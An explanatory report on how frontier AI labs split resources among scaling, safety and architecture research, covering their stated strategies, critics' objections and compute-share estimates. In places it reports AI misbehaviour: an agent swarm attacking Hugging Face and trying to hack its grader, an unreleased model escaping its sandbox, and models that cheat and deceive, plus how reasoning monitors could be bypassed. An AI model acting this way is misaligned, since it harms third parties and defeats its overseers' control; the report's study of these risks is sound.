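# How frontier AI labs divide their research among scaling, safety and new architectures

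## The three kinds of research and the resources they share

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their research falls roughly into three kinds. Scaling improves models of the present design by training them with more computation. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause serious harm. Architecture research looks for new network designs. A lab's research portfolio is how it divides its resources among the three. Labs rarely publish this division, though it affects how quickly models gain new abilities and whether the methods for controlling them keep up.

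### The labs

Five American-owned labs come up most often in discussions of the frontier. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, covers the same five. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some way behind.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, a coding product called Codex, and access to its models for use in other companies' software. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board and can replace directors at any time. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and investors and current and former staff 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a further $122 billion funding round in March 2026, which has probably changed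 those stakes. Microsoft also takes a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, as Mawson (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*.

Anthropic sells the Claude models and the coding assistant Claude Code. On November 19, 2026, it became the first major AI lab to trade on a stock exchange, and it ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, but none of those shares carries a vote (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in the business elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google therefore have no vote on how Anthropic divides its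 research, though they rent Anthropic much of its hardware, resell its models for a fee and sell rival models of their own.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside their shareholders' returns. The other three labs are part of larger businesses. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, which Google sells to companies through its cloud service and builds into its own products. Meta Superintelligence Labs belongs to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok. It merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX five months before changing its name from xAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

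### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining sets most of them. The lab splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the network guess each token from the ones before it. After every batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, because these help it guess the next token.

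The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks, so the lab trains it further. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of good examples. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

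In May 2026, Musk posted that a new Grok model had finished its main training and was being fine-tuned. He said reinforcement learning would start within days and that he expected to release the model in two to three weeks. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reprinted the post in *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*. The run that produces a released model is called the final training run. Researchers first do many smaller runs to try out mixtures of data, training settings and designs, and most of the resulting models never reach customers.

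### Scaling and architecture

Compute means computation on AI chips, measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars. Scaling means improving a model by using more compute to train it, through more parameters, more data or longer reinforcement learning. The compute needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. Labs like scaling because it is fairly predictable. The model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". Besides buying chips, labs have to find enough good text, devise tasks for reinforcement learning, and keep tens of thousands of chips working on a single job while some of them break.

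An architecture is the design of a network, which specifies the operations it performs on tokens, their order, and how information passes between tokens. Nearly all frontier language models use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and the network computes how much weight each earlier token gets. If a text begins "The keys to the old cabinet", the model needs information from "keys" to predict "are" instead of "is" as the next word, and attention supplies it. A second step in the layer then processes each token's list separately.

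Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time. A transformer handles all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel and is much of the reason scaling became practical. Like chatbots, the algorithms that choose posts for an Instagram feed are large transformers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

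Transformers are inefficient on long inputs because attention compares each token with every earlier one. A document twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Much architecture research aims to replace that step with one that needs less computation. Other projects change the rest of the layer, for example by sending each token through only part of the network.

Scaling and architecture research are both capability research, meaning work whose main effect is to let models do more. A design that reaches the same capability with less compute is also an example of algorithmic progress, a broader term that includes better data and better training methods. In the three-way division, an improved recipe for training data belongs with scaling because it improves how models are trained without changing the architecture.

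### The branches of safety research

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. In a typical project, they give a model programming tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating, count how often it cheats, and change the training so that it cheats less often.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out how it arrives at its output. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team found a pattern of activity in one Claude model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team amplified the pattern, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was good evidence that the team had interpreted the pattern correctly.

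Dangerous-capability testing estimates how much harm a model could do if it, or someone using it, tried to. Testers might put the model in an isolated simulation of a company's network and record how many steps of a break-in it completes without help. Misuse safeguards limit what users can get from a model with such abilities. The most common is a classifier, a smaller model that scans requests and replies and blocks those about topics such as growing a pathogen.

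People in the field disagree about how much of this counts as safety work, and instruction training shows why. A freshly pretrained model, given a question, may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To fix this, a lab collects examples of requests with suitable answers and fine-tunes the model on them. It then has people compare pairs of the model's answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and uses those predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. The resulting model does what its user intends far more often, which is alignment in the plainest sense. The same training also turns the model into a product people can use, so it is capability research by any commercial measure.

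How research is labelled can affect an estimate more than anything else. Suppose a lab spends 100 units of compute on research, of which 5 go to work that everyone would call safety and 10 go to instruction training. Its safety share is 15% if instruction training counts as safety and 5% if it doesn't.

### Compute, researchers, money and time

All three kinds of research draw on the same compute, researchers, money and time. The conflict is clearest with compute. A chip-hour can be used only once, and an idle one can't be saved for later. A thousand chips running an interpretability experiment for a month use about 720,000 chip-hours that could have gone to testing a new architecture, to a larger training run, or to running trained models for customers (inference). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, whereas a larger share went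 to R&D the year before.

The labs differ considerably in how much compute they have and whom they must share it with. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their compute for December 2025, in thousands of "H100 equivalents". One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Rents nearly all from cloud companies |
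| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | A share of Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Rents nearly all, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | A share of Meta's own, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | Mostly its own data centers in Memphis |

At Google and Meta, research competes with other parts of the business for chips before research managers decide how to use them. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes selling Gemini to companies, and DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta divided its computing power about equally between frontier AI and the systems that pick ads and posts, though Epoch AI thinks frontier AI's share has since grown.

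A lab that runs short of chips can rent more, but the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. In the same period, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone amounted to nearly half of the computing capacity SpaceXAI had been using in December. The deal brought SpaceXAI a large income but left it with fewer chips for its own models, at least until it could finish expanding the second site.

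A lab can use money to get the other resources, but this takes time and is hard to reverse. Lichtenberg reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. A lab with contracts like these can still choose which team gets the chips, but two years in, it would find it much harder to move the money to salaries for safety researchers.

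Researchers are also scarce, and they care about compute. When Meta was recruiting top researchers in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered them enormous pay and promised that the new lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". Few people can do frontier research without chips, so even a large team can do little if its share of compute is small. Skills do carry over between the three kinds of research. An engineer who can keep a huge training run stable could also build excellent interpretability tools, but couldn't do both jobs at the same time.

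Calendar time matters most just before a release. Musk's schedule for Grok left two to three weeks for the remaining fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any testing of the finished model. Labs can start testing unfinished versions earlier, but the version the public will use exists only at the end. A lab can also deliberately delay more capable models, a practice known in the field as pacing, and accept that a competitor may release one first.

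### What outsiders can measure

The labs' own essays and policies are the easiest evidence to find. They record what leaders say they intend and why, which helps readers judge the leaders' reasoning, but they are weak evidence of the resources teams actually receive.

Estimates of computing power measure the labs' resources more directly. Epoch AI bases its estimates on financial filings, analysts' figures, studies of large data centers and, where available, the labs' disclosures of electrical power. OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity in terms of power over several years. Estimates for DeepMind range from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because nobody outside Google knows how it allocates its chips. These estimates can sometimes separate research from serving customers, and experiments from final training runs, but they contain very little information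 about which research team used a given chip.

Publication counts and staff lists sort work by subject, but labs choose what to publish. A lab has more reason to keep a profitable training method secret than a safety result, so paper counts probably overstate safety's share of the research. Case histories of products and safety promises show what a company did when two aims conflicted, but there are few of them, and the dramatic ones get most of the attention.

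Controlled experiments, usually on models far smaller than the frontier, can measure how much of an improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods. Researchers can settle some questions about architecture by examining released models if the developer publishes the parameters or a technical description, but the leading American labs mostly keep both private for their best models. Researchers can also use formal models to calculate the best split under stated assumptions, such as how fast safety research yields results, though those assumptions are usually the part with the least data behind them.

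## How the labs argue that the three kinds of research fit together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all hold that they can make AI safer while continuing to build it, because safety researchers learn most from models close to the frontier. To explain why, Anthropic stresses what its researchers can do with a strong model inside the lab, while OpenAI stresses what everyone learns once people start using one. Google DeepMind has planned much of its safety work on the expectation that future models will work much like present ones. Anthropic and OpenAI write little about where new architectures fit in.

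### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company that fears AI would build it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will probably become far more capable within a decade or so, because developers keep adding compute and more compute makes models better.
2. Nobody knows how to train a very powerful model to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.
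3. Researchers will find out mainly through experiments on real models, since theory alone can't tell them which problems will arise.
4. Many of those experiments need models at or near the frontier.
5. To run them, and to put the results into use quickly, an organization has to work with such models and also give priority to safety.

Anthropic concludes that a safety-minded company should build frontier models.

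The first premise comes from the experience of Anthropic's founders. Several of them worked on scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. They thought then that logical reasoning, or handling images as well as text, might be a barrier that scaling couldn't overcome. Models had passed several of those barriers by 2023. Anthropic added that it might have preferred the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

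The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers who believe in experiments could in principle run them on small models instead of working at the frontier, but it gave four reasons for thinking this isn't enough. The most serious problems, such as a model deceiving its developers, might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

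These reasons apply to much of safety research, but not all of it. In the same document, Anthropic planned to deliberately train deceptive tendencies into models too small to do harm, and said it would not do this with dangerous models. Its interpretability team had also achieved some early successes on small language models. Researchers can test how much of the remaining work needs frontier models.

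Anthropic admitted that the fourth premise creates a difficult trade-off. Safety research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but if the most careful researchers stayed well behind the frontier, work that Anthropic considers vital would go much more slowly. The company called this a balancing act and offered no formula for weighing the two concerns. As an example, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

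Anthropic sorts its research into three types, which don't match the division into scaling, safety and architecture. "Capabilities" covers anything that makes models generally better or more efficient, so it includes both scaling and architecture research. "Alignment capabilities" covers new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods worked and will still work on stronger models, and it includes interpretability. Anthropic compares the last two to a blue team, which builds defenses, and a red team, which looks for holes in them.

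Under this scheme, Anthropic takes a side in the dispute over instruction training by counting reinforcement learning from human judgments as safety research, even though the method also makes money. Anthropic argues that later safety methods grew out of it and that a more honest model is more useful to alignment researchers. Developers who see that alignment work makes products more valuable may also invest more in it. These arguments have some merit, but a reader comparing labs needs separate figures for instruction training and for undisputed safety research.

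The company also spreads its bets over how hard the safety problem will turn out to be.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing alignment methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and work on misuse and economic disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough focused research can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful models and spread them |
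| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect the evidence and press the world's institutions to stop development |

Developers may find it hard to tell which scenario they are in, because a model could pass every test without being safe. Anthropic invests in interpretability partly because looking inside a model might show whether it is safe when testing its behavior can't. The company says it should act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true until it has good evidence to the contrary.

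Anthropic's "portfolio approach" covers only safety research. The company did not say how much capability research should accompany the safety work, or how bad the evidence would have to become before it moved chips from one to the other. It said only that it expected to adjust its allocation quickly as it learned more.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revised the argument in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

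Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could, in 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

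When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

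The new essay still holds that safety research needs strong models, but draws a different conclusion. In 2023, Anthropic needed better models to give its safety researchers something worth studying. Amodei says they now have plenty to study but not enough time. If so, another large training run would do less for safety than another year spent studying existing models, and scaling and safety compete for calendar time as well as chips.

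Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic delayed its own next large training run. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

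### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrives in stages, people and governments can adjust and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low.

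*How we think about safety and alignment* explains why OpenAI thinks deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems, in which case developers should practice by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, using the current system is the best way to prepare for the next one.

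The argument holds only if capability rises without large jumps, successive models are alike enough for lessons to carry over, and real use turns up problems that testing misses. OpenAI's evidence is strongest for the third condition. In the summer of 2026 it let some of its staff use a model trained for very long tasks and found kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. It withdrew the model, built new tests and closer monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as support for gradual deployment. The episode does show that real use is informative, but because the users were a small group inside the company, it supports long internal trials better than early public release.

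OpenAI also expects capability research to help safety directly. It reports using the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's own alignment, and it looks for safety methods that get stronger as models do. OpenAI says it is "not yet proven" that this will work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also acknowledges that safety is harder to measure than skill at, say, mathematics, and therefore harder to optimize. A research manager may well favor a project with a clear score over one without, even if nobody has decided that safety matters less.

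Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account of its own history. OpenAI had cited GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of its old, overcautious thinking. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, so it was already deploying gradually, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He also thought the new account put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) reported that he feared it would make the company inclined to release a model unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called the worry over GPT-2 "misplaced", according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure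 of that in 2019, and Brundage was concerned with what a developer should do before it knows whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI has moved toward pacing too. It said in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that experimental safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI dates a pause in training and testing to September, so it may have paused more than once.

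On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to justify both building AI and holding back with a single principle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that AI should give people more power over their lives and leave them in control of the future. They gave this as their reason both to keep building AI, which is already helping with science and with defense against cyberattacks, and to propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Safety research has a more definite job under this principle than in the older documents, since labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs kept to it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

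Architecture hardly comes up in these arguments. Brockman did discuss it in the Big Technology interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, when he explained why the company had given up video generation. He believes OpenAI's core language models are the right architecture to bet on. If he is right, a lab needn't do much research on alternatives, and lessons from one model are more likely to apply to the next.

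### Google DeepMind's even split

Google DeepMind gives more weight to new ideas. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said on the company's podcast in December 2025 that about half of its effort went to scaling and half to innovation. He was betting that AGI would require both.

Heads of frontier labs rarely put a number on the split, but Hassabis's is hard to use. He gave a round figure in conversation and didn't say whether "effort" meant people, chips or something looser. "Innovation" could include new training methods and new kinds of data as well as new architectures. He didn't include safety as a category, so a lab could devote 2% or 20% of its resources to safety and still divide the remainder in half.

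The main document on safety is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to develop within the current paradigm, broadly the training of large neural networks with growing amounts of compute and data. They also assume that capability will rise without large jumps as long as compute and research effort rise gradually, and that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. Because they think very capable AI could arrive by 2030, they want protective measures that a lab could put in place at short notice, so they concentrate on methods that fit easily into current training.

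The plan is sensible if time is short, because a safety method for an unknown architecture is hard to test, and useless if that architecture is never developed. The plan fits less comfortably with Hassabis's remark. If half of the lab's effort goes into finding something new, that research could make the safety plan out of date. The research and the plan would conflict if DeepMind replaced the transformer with something that learned or stored information in a very different way, but not if the innovations stayed within the paradigm, as a more efficient form of attention probably would.

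### Whether the labs speed up a race

Critics of all three labs say that each new frontier model pushes competitors to build a better one, so the labs' safety research may be good, but the labs are shortening the time available for it. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, made a version of this criticism about Anthropic's founding argument. He complained that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to any safety work it published.

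Amodei's answer is his "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that behaves responsibly and succeeds commercially shows that others can do the same, and competition for staff and customers then pushes them to follow. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Amodei is in a good position to see this happen, but he doesn't say how often it has, and a practice that attracts recruits could still be superficial and require little effort.

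Amodei also concedes much of the critics' point. The Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing competitors into both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low. He also pointed to Amodei's remark that a company in second place can still exert some of the same influence, in which case the influence alone doesn't justify being first.

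Anthropic's position has changed over the years. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and Amodei once said on a podcast that labs shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than everyone else's. rahulxyz (2026) quoted that remark in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and argued that people should judge the labs by their actions. Since 2023, when the heads of the leading labs signed a public warning about AI's dangers, they have released one stronger model after another. The releases from those three years are better evidence than the ones that came within weeks of Amodei's September essay, which prove little because the labs had probably trained those models months earlier.

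Some outsiders defend the strategy on other grounds. The writer Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause but wants a fallback in case nobody can arrange one. In the fallback he describes in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of those that don't. Shortly before superintelligence, they stop and use their lead to do alignment research with the help of very advanced models. If a careful company quits early, someone else takes the lead.

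How well this works depends largely on the length of the lead. Alexander's examples assume leads of two and six months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepts some of the case for Anthropic, including that it has probably improved competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If CA23 is right, Anthropic could provide only a few weeks of that on its own, and the rest would have to come from agreements with other companies and governments.

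That makes the labs' willingness to seek such agreements important. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posting as So8res (2026), he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. The calls for pacing are at least a start on that. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours. OpenAI argues that careful labs fall behind without shared rules, and says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

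### Whether the reasoning is self-interested

Each lab has reached the conclusion that it should keep doing what it sells. Matuschak noticed this about Anthropic in particular. The founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and the company had not explained how it would resist them. Those reasons are larger now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. The same goes for OpenAI, which is paid when people use its models and holds that their use makes AI safer. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, added that AI is safer when many people have access to it, which is also good for sales. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

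The proposals to slow down have drawn the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to the industry regulating itself and observed that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. The blogger Rod Trent (2026) was blunter in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat", meaning that it protects the leader from its rivals.

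Anthropic would gain something from a general slowdown, since a leader keeps its lead if everyone slows equally. But it would also lose the income from better models, and it has promised its suppliers enormous sums over the coming years. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger. A motive doesn't make an argument false, but it does give readers a reason to give less weight to the parts they can't check, such as a lab's judgment that its own safeguards are adequate.

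Anthropic conceded in 2023 that working on AI might bias its views. Amodei now says that the company has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases outside pressure may have left it little choice.

The offer to admit outside evaluators is a better reply, because it doesn't ask anyone to trust the company's intentions. Amodei justifies it by acknowledging that, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, cites that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) as proof that a long report can be incomplete. Evaluators with an employee's access could in principle also find out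 how much compute each kind of research gets, though Amodei describes their job as checking safety practices and reporting incidents.

### Whether safety work carries over to later models

All three labs assume that what researchers learn from present models will help with future ones, though they express doubts about this. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Anthropic has warned that some problems may appear only once a model is clever enough to understand its own situation and deceive people. It has also warned that a hopeless situation could look like an easy one until very late.

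OpenAI and MIRI draw opposite conclusions from these doubts. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles and takes it to mean learning by deploying. In a reply to earlier criticism, which Neowin reprinted in 2024 in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Altman and Brockman wrote that nobody has a "proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that experience can help. MIRI argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without doing so. The two sides disagree mainly about how large and how sudden the first serious failure might be. MIRI could accept both of Altman and Brockman's statements and still want to wait, because learning from mistakes works well when the mistakes are small enough to recover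 from.

Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for his own argument. If the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about the models of 2026, then the models of 2026 might be too primitive for researchers to learn much about later ones. He could answer that a threshold has been crossed, because current models already cheat and deceive, and these are the behaviors that researchers most need to understand. That is plausible, and it makes current models much better to study than the old ones. But a method that stops a current model from cheating might not stop a later model that is better at hiding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a similar view of the company as a whole. He argues that its approach looks good if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and grim if the problems are much harder than that.

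OpenAI's trial of its long-running model offers a little evidence for both sides. The company's tests, designed around earlier models, missed new kinds of failure, so the lessons from those models didn't fully apply. The company then found the failures during limited use and could respond to them, though it might have had less time to do so with a more capable model.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection, so that the failure of one needn't be a disaster, and looks for safety methods that improve as its models do. Anthropic has researchers who look for where its alignment methods fail. Both approaches are more convincing for a larger model of a familiar design than for a new design.

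A new architecture could weaken safety measures even if it made models no more capable. An interpretability tool that traces information through a transformer's attention steps may not work on a network without attention. Many labs also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and a design that did more of its reasoning internally would leave less to monitor. Shah and colleagues rely on gradual progress to catch such problems. If capability rises in small steps, researchers have a chance to notice a flawed assumption before the model can do great harm. But a change of architecture could remove a safeguard all at once, even while capability was still rising slowly.

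## Where the compute goes

The labs' case for combining safety and capability research does not specify what share of research compute should go to safety. A few days after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during one week in July.

### Anthropic's count for one week

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents working inside the lab, and how the lab allocates its compute. One of Anthropic's reasons for including compute, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips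 sit in large buildings, draw a great deal of power and run software that can log every job, so an auditor could check how they are used much more easily than how a research director spends their time.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives Anthropic's estimate that 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D from July 13 to July 20 went to safety research. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as a separate block of compute that runs the company's safety classifiers.

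Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human judgments as safety research in 2023, but it presumably falls on the capability side under this rule. Everything the company called safety research that year could therefore account for well over 6% of compute.

Anthropic gave a second compute figure, about 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that it is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning R&D that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that AI-driven research used 12% of all the company's R&D compute. IT之家 is more likely to be right because its account appeared within a day of the original and includes the exclusions and caveats, while the EconoTimes item is a few short paragraphs published five weeks later.

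If IT之家's reading is right, safety gets 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, about twice its 6% share of all R&D compute. AI-driven research then used at most about half of R&D compute, because the safety work within it can't exceed the company's total safety work. If EconoTimes's reading is right, AI-driven research used about an eighth of R&D compute.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That widely reported figure is a share of tasks and should not be confused with either of the numbers above. Anthropic collected roughly 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Some research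 tasks need a few minutes on one chip and others need thousands of chips for weeks, so a quarter of the tasks could use almost any share of the compute.

One week is a short sample for a lab that trains its largest models in long, separate runs. If a lab has 100,000 chips doing research, with 6,000 on safety work and 40,000 on a final training run, safety's share is 6%. If the lab moves those 40,000 chips to serving customers when the run ends, safety's share rises to 10%, even though safety work still uses 6,000 chips. To judge whether 6% was typical, a reader would need to know what Anthropic was training in mid-July, or to see the same figure for many other weeks.

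Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's effort. This is reasonable, since a team can spend months designing a test for deception and run it in an afternoon. But a company could use the same argument to defend almost any share, including 1%. Better evidence of priorities would be how often safety teams ask for chips and don't get them.

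Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype and says that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. It has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would monitor these figures. It expects the numbers to change if labs agree on pacing. The possible uses it discussed include reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

### From research compute to all compute

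The 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. Safety's share of all the company's compute is 6% multiplied by R&D's share of the total, so it must be smaller:

| If R&D uses this share of all compute | safety research uses this share |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 4.2% |

The middle row matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, when research and customers each took about half of the compute. Anthropic's split may be different. Including the safety classifiers, which run alongside customer traffic to prevent harm, would raise the result somewhat. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety also needs careful comparison, because it was for 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, which is yet another base.

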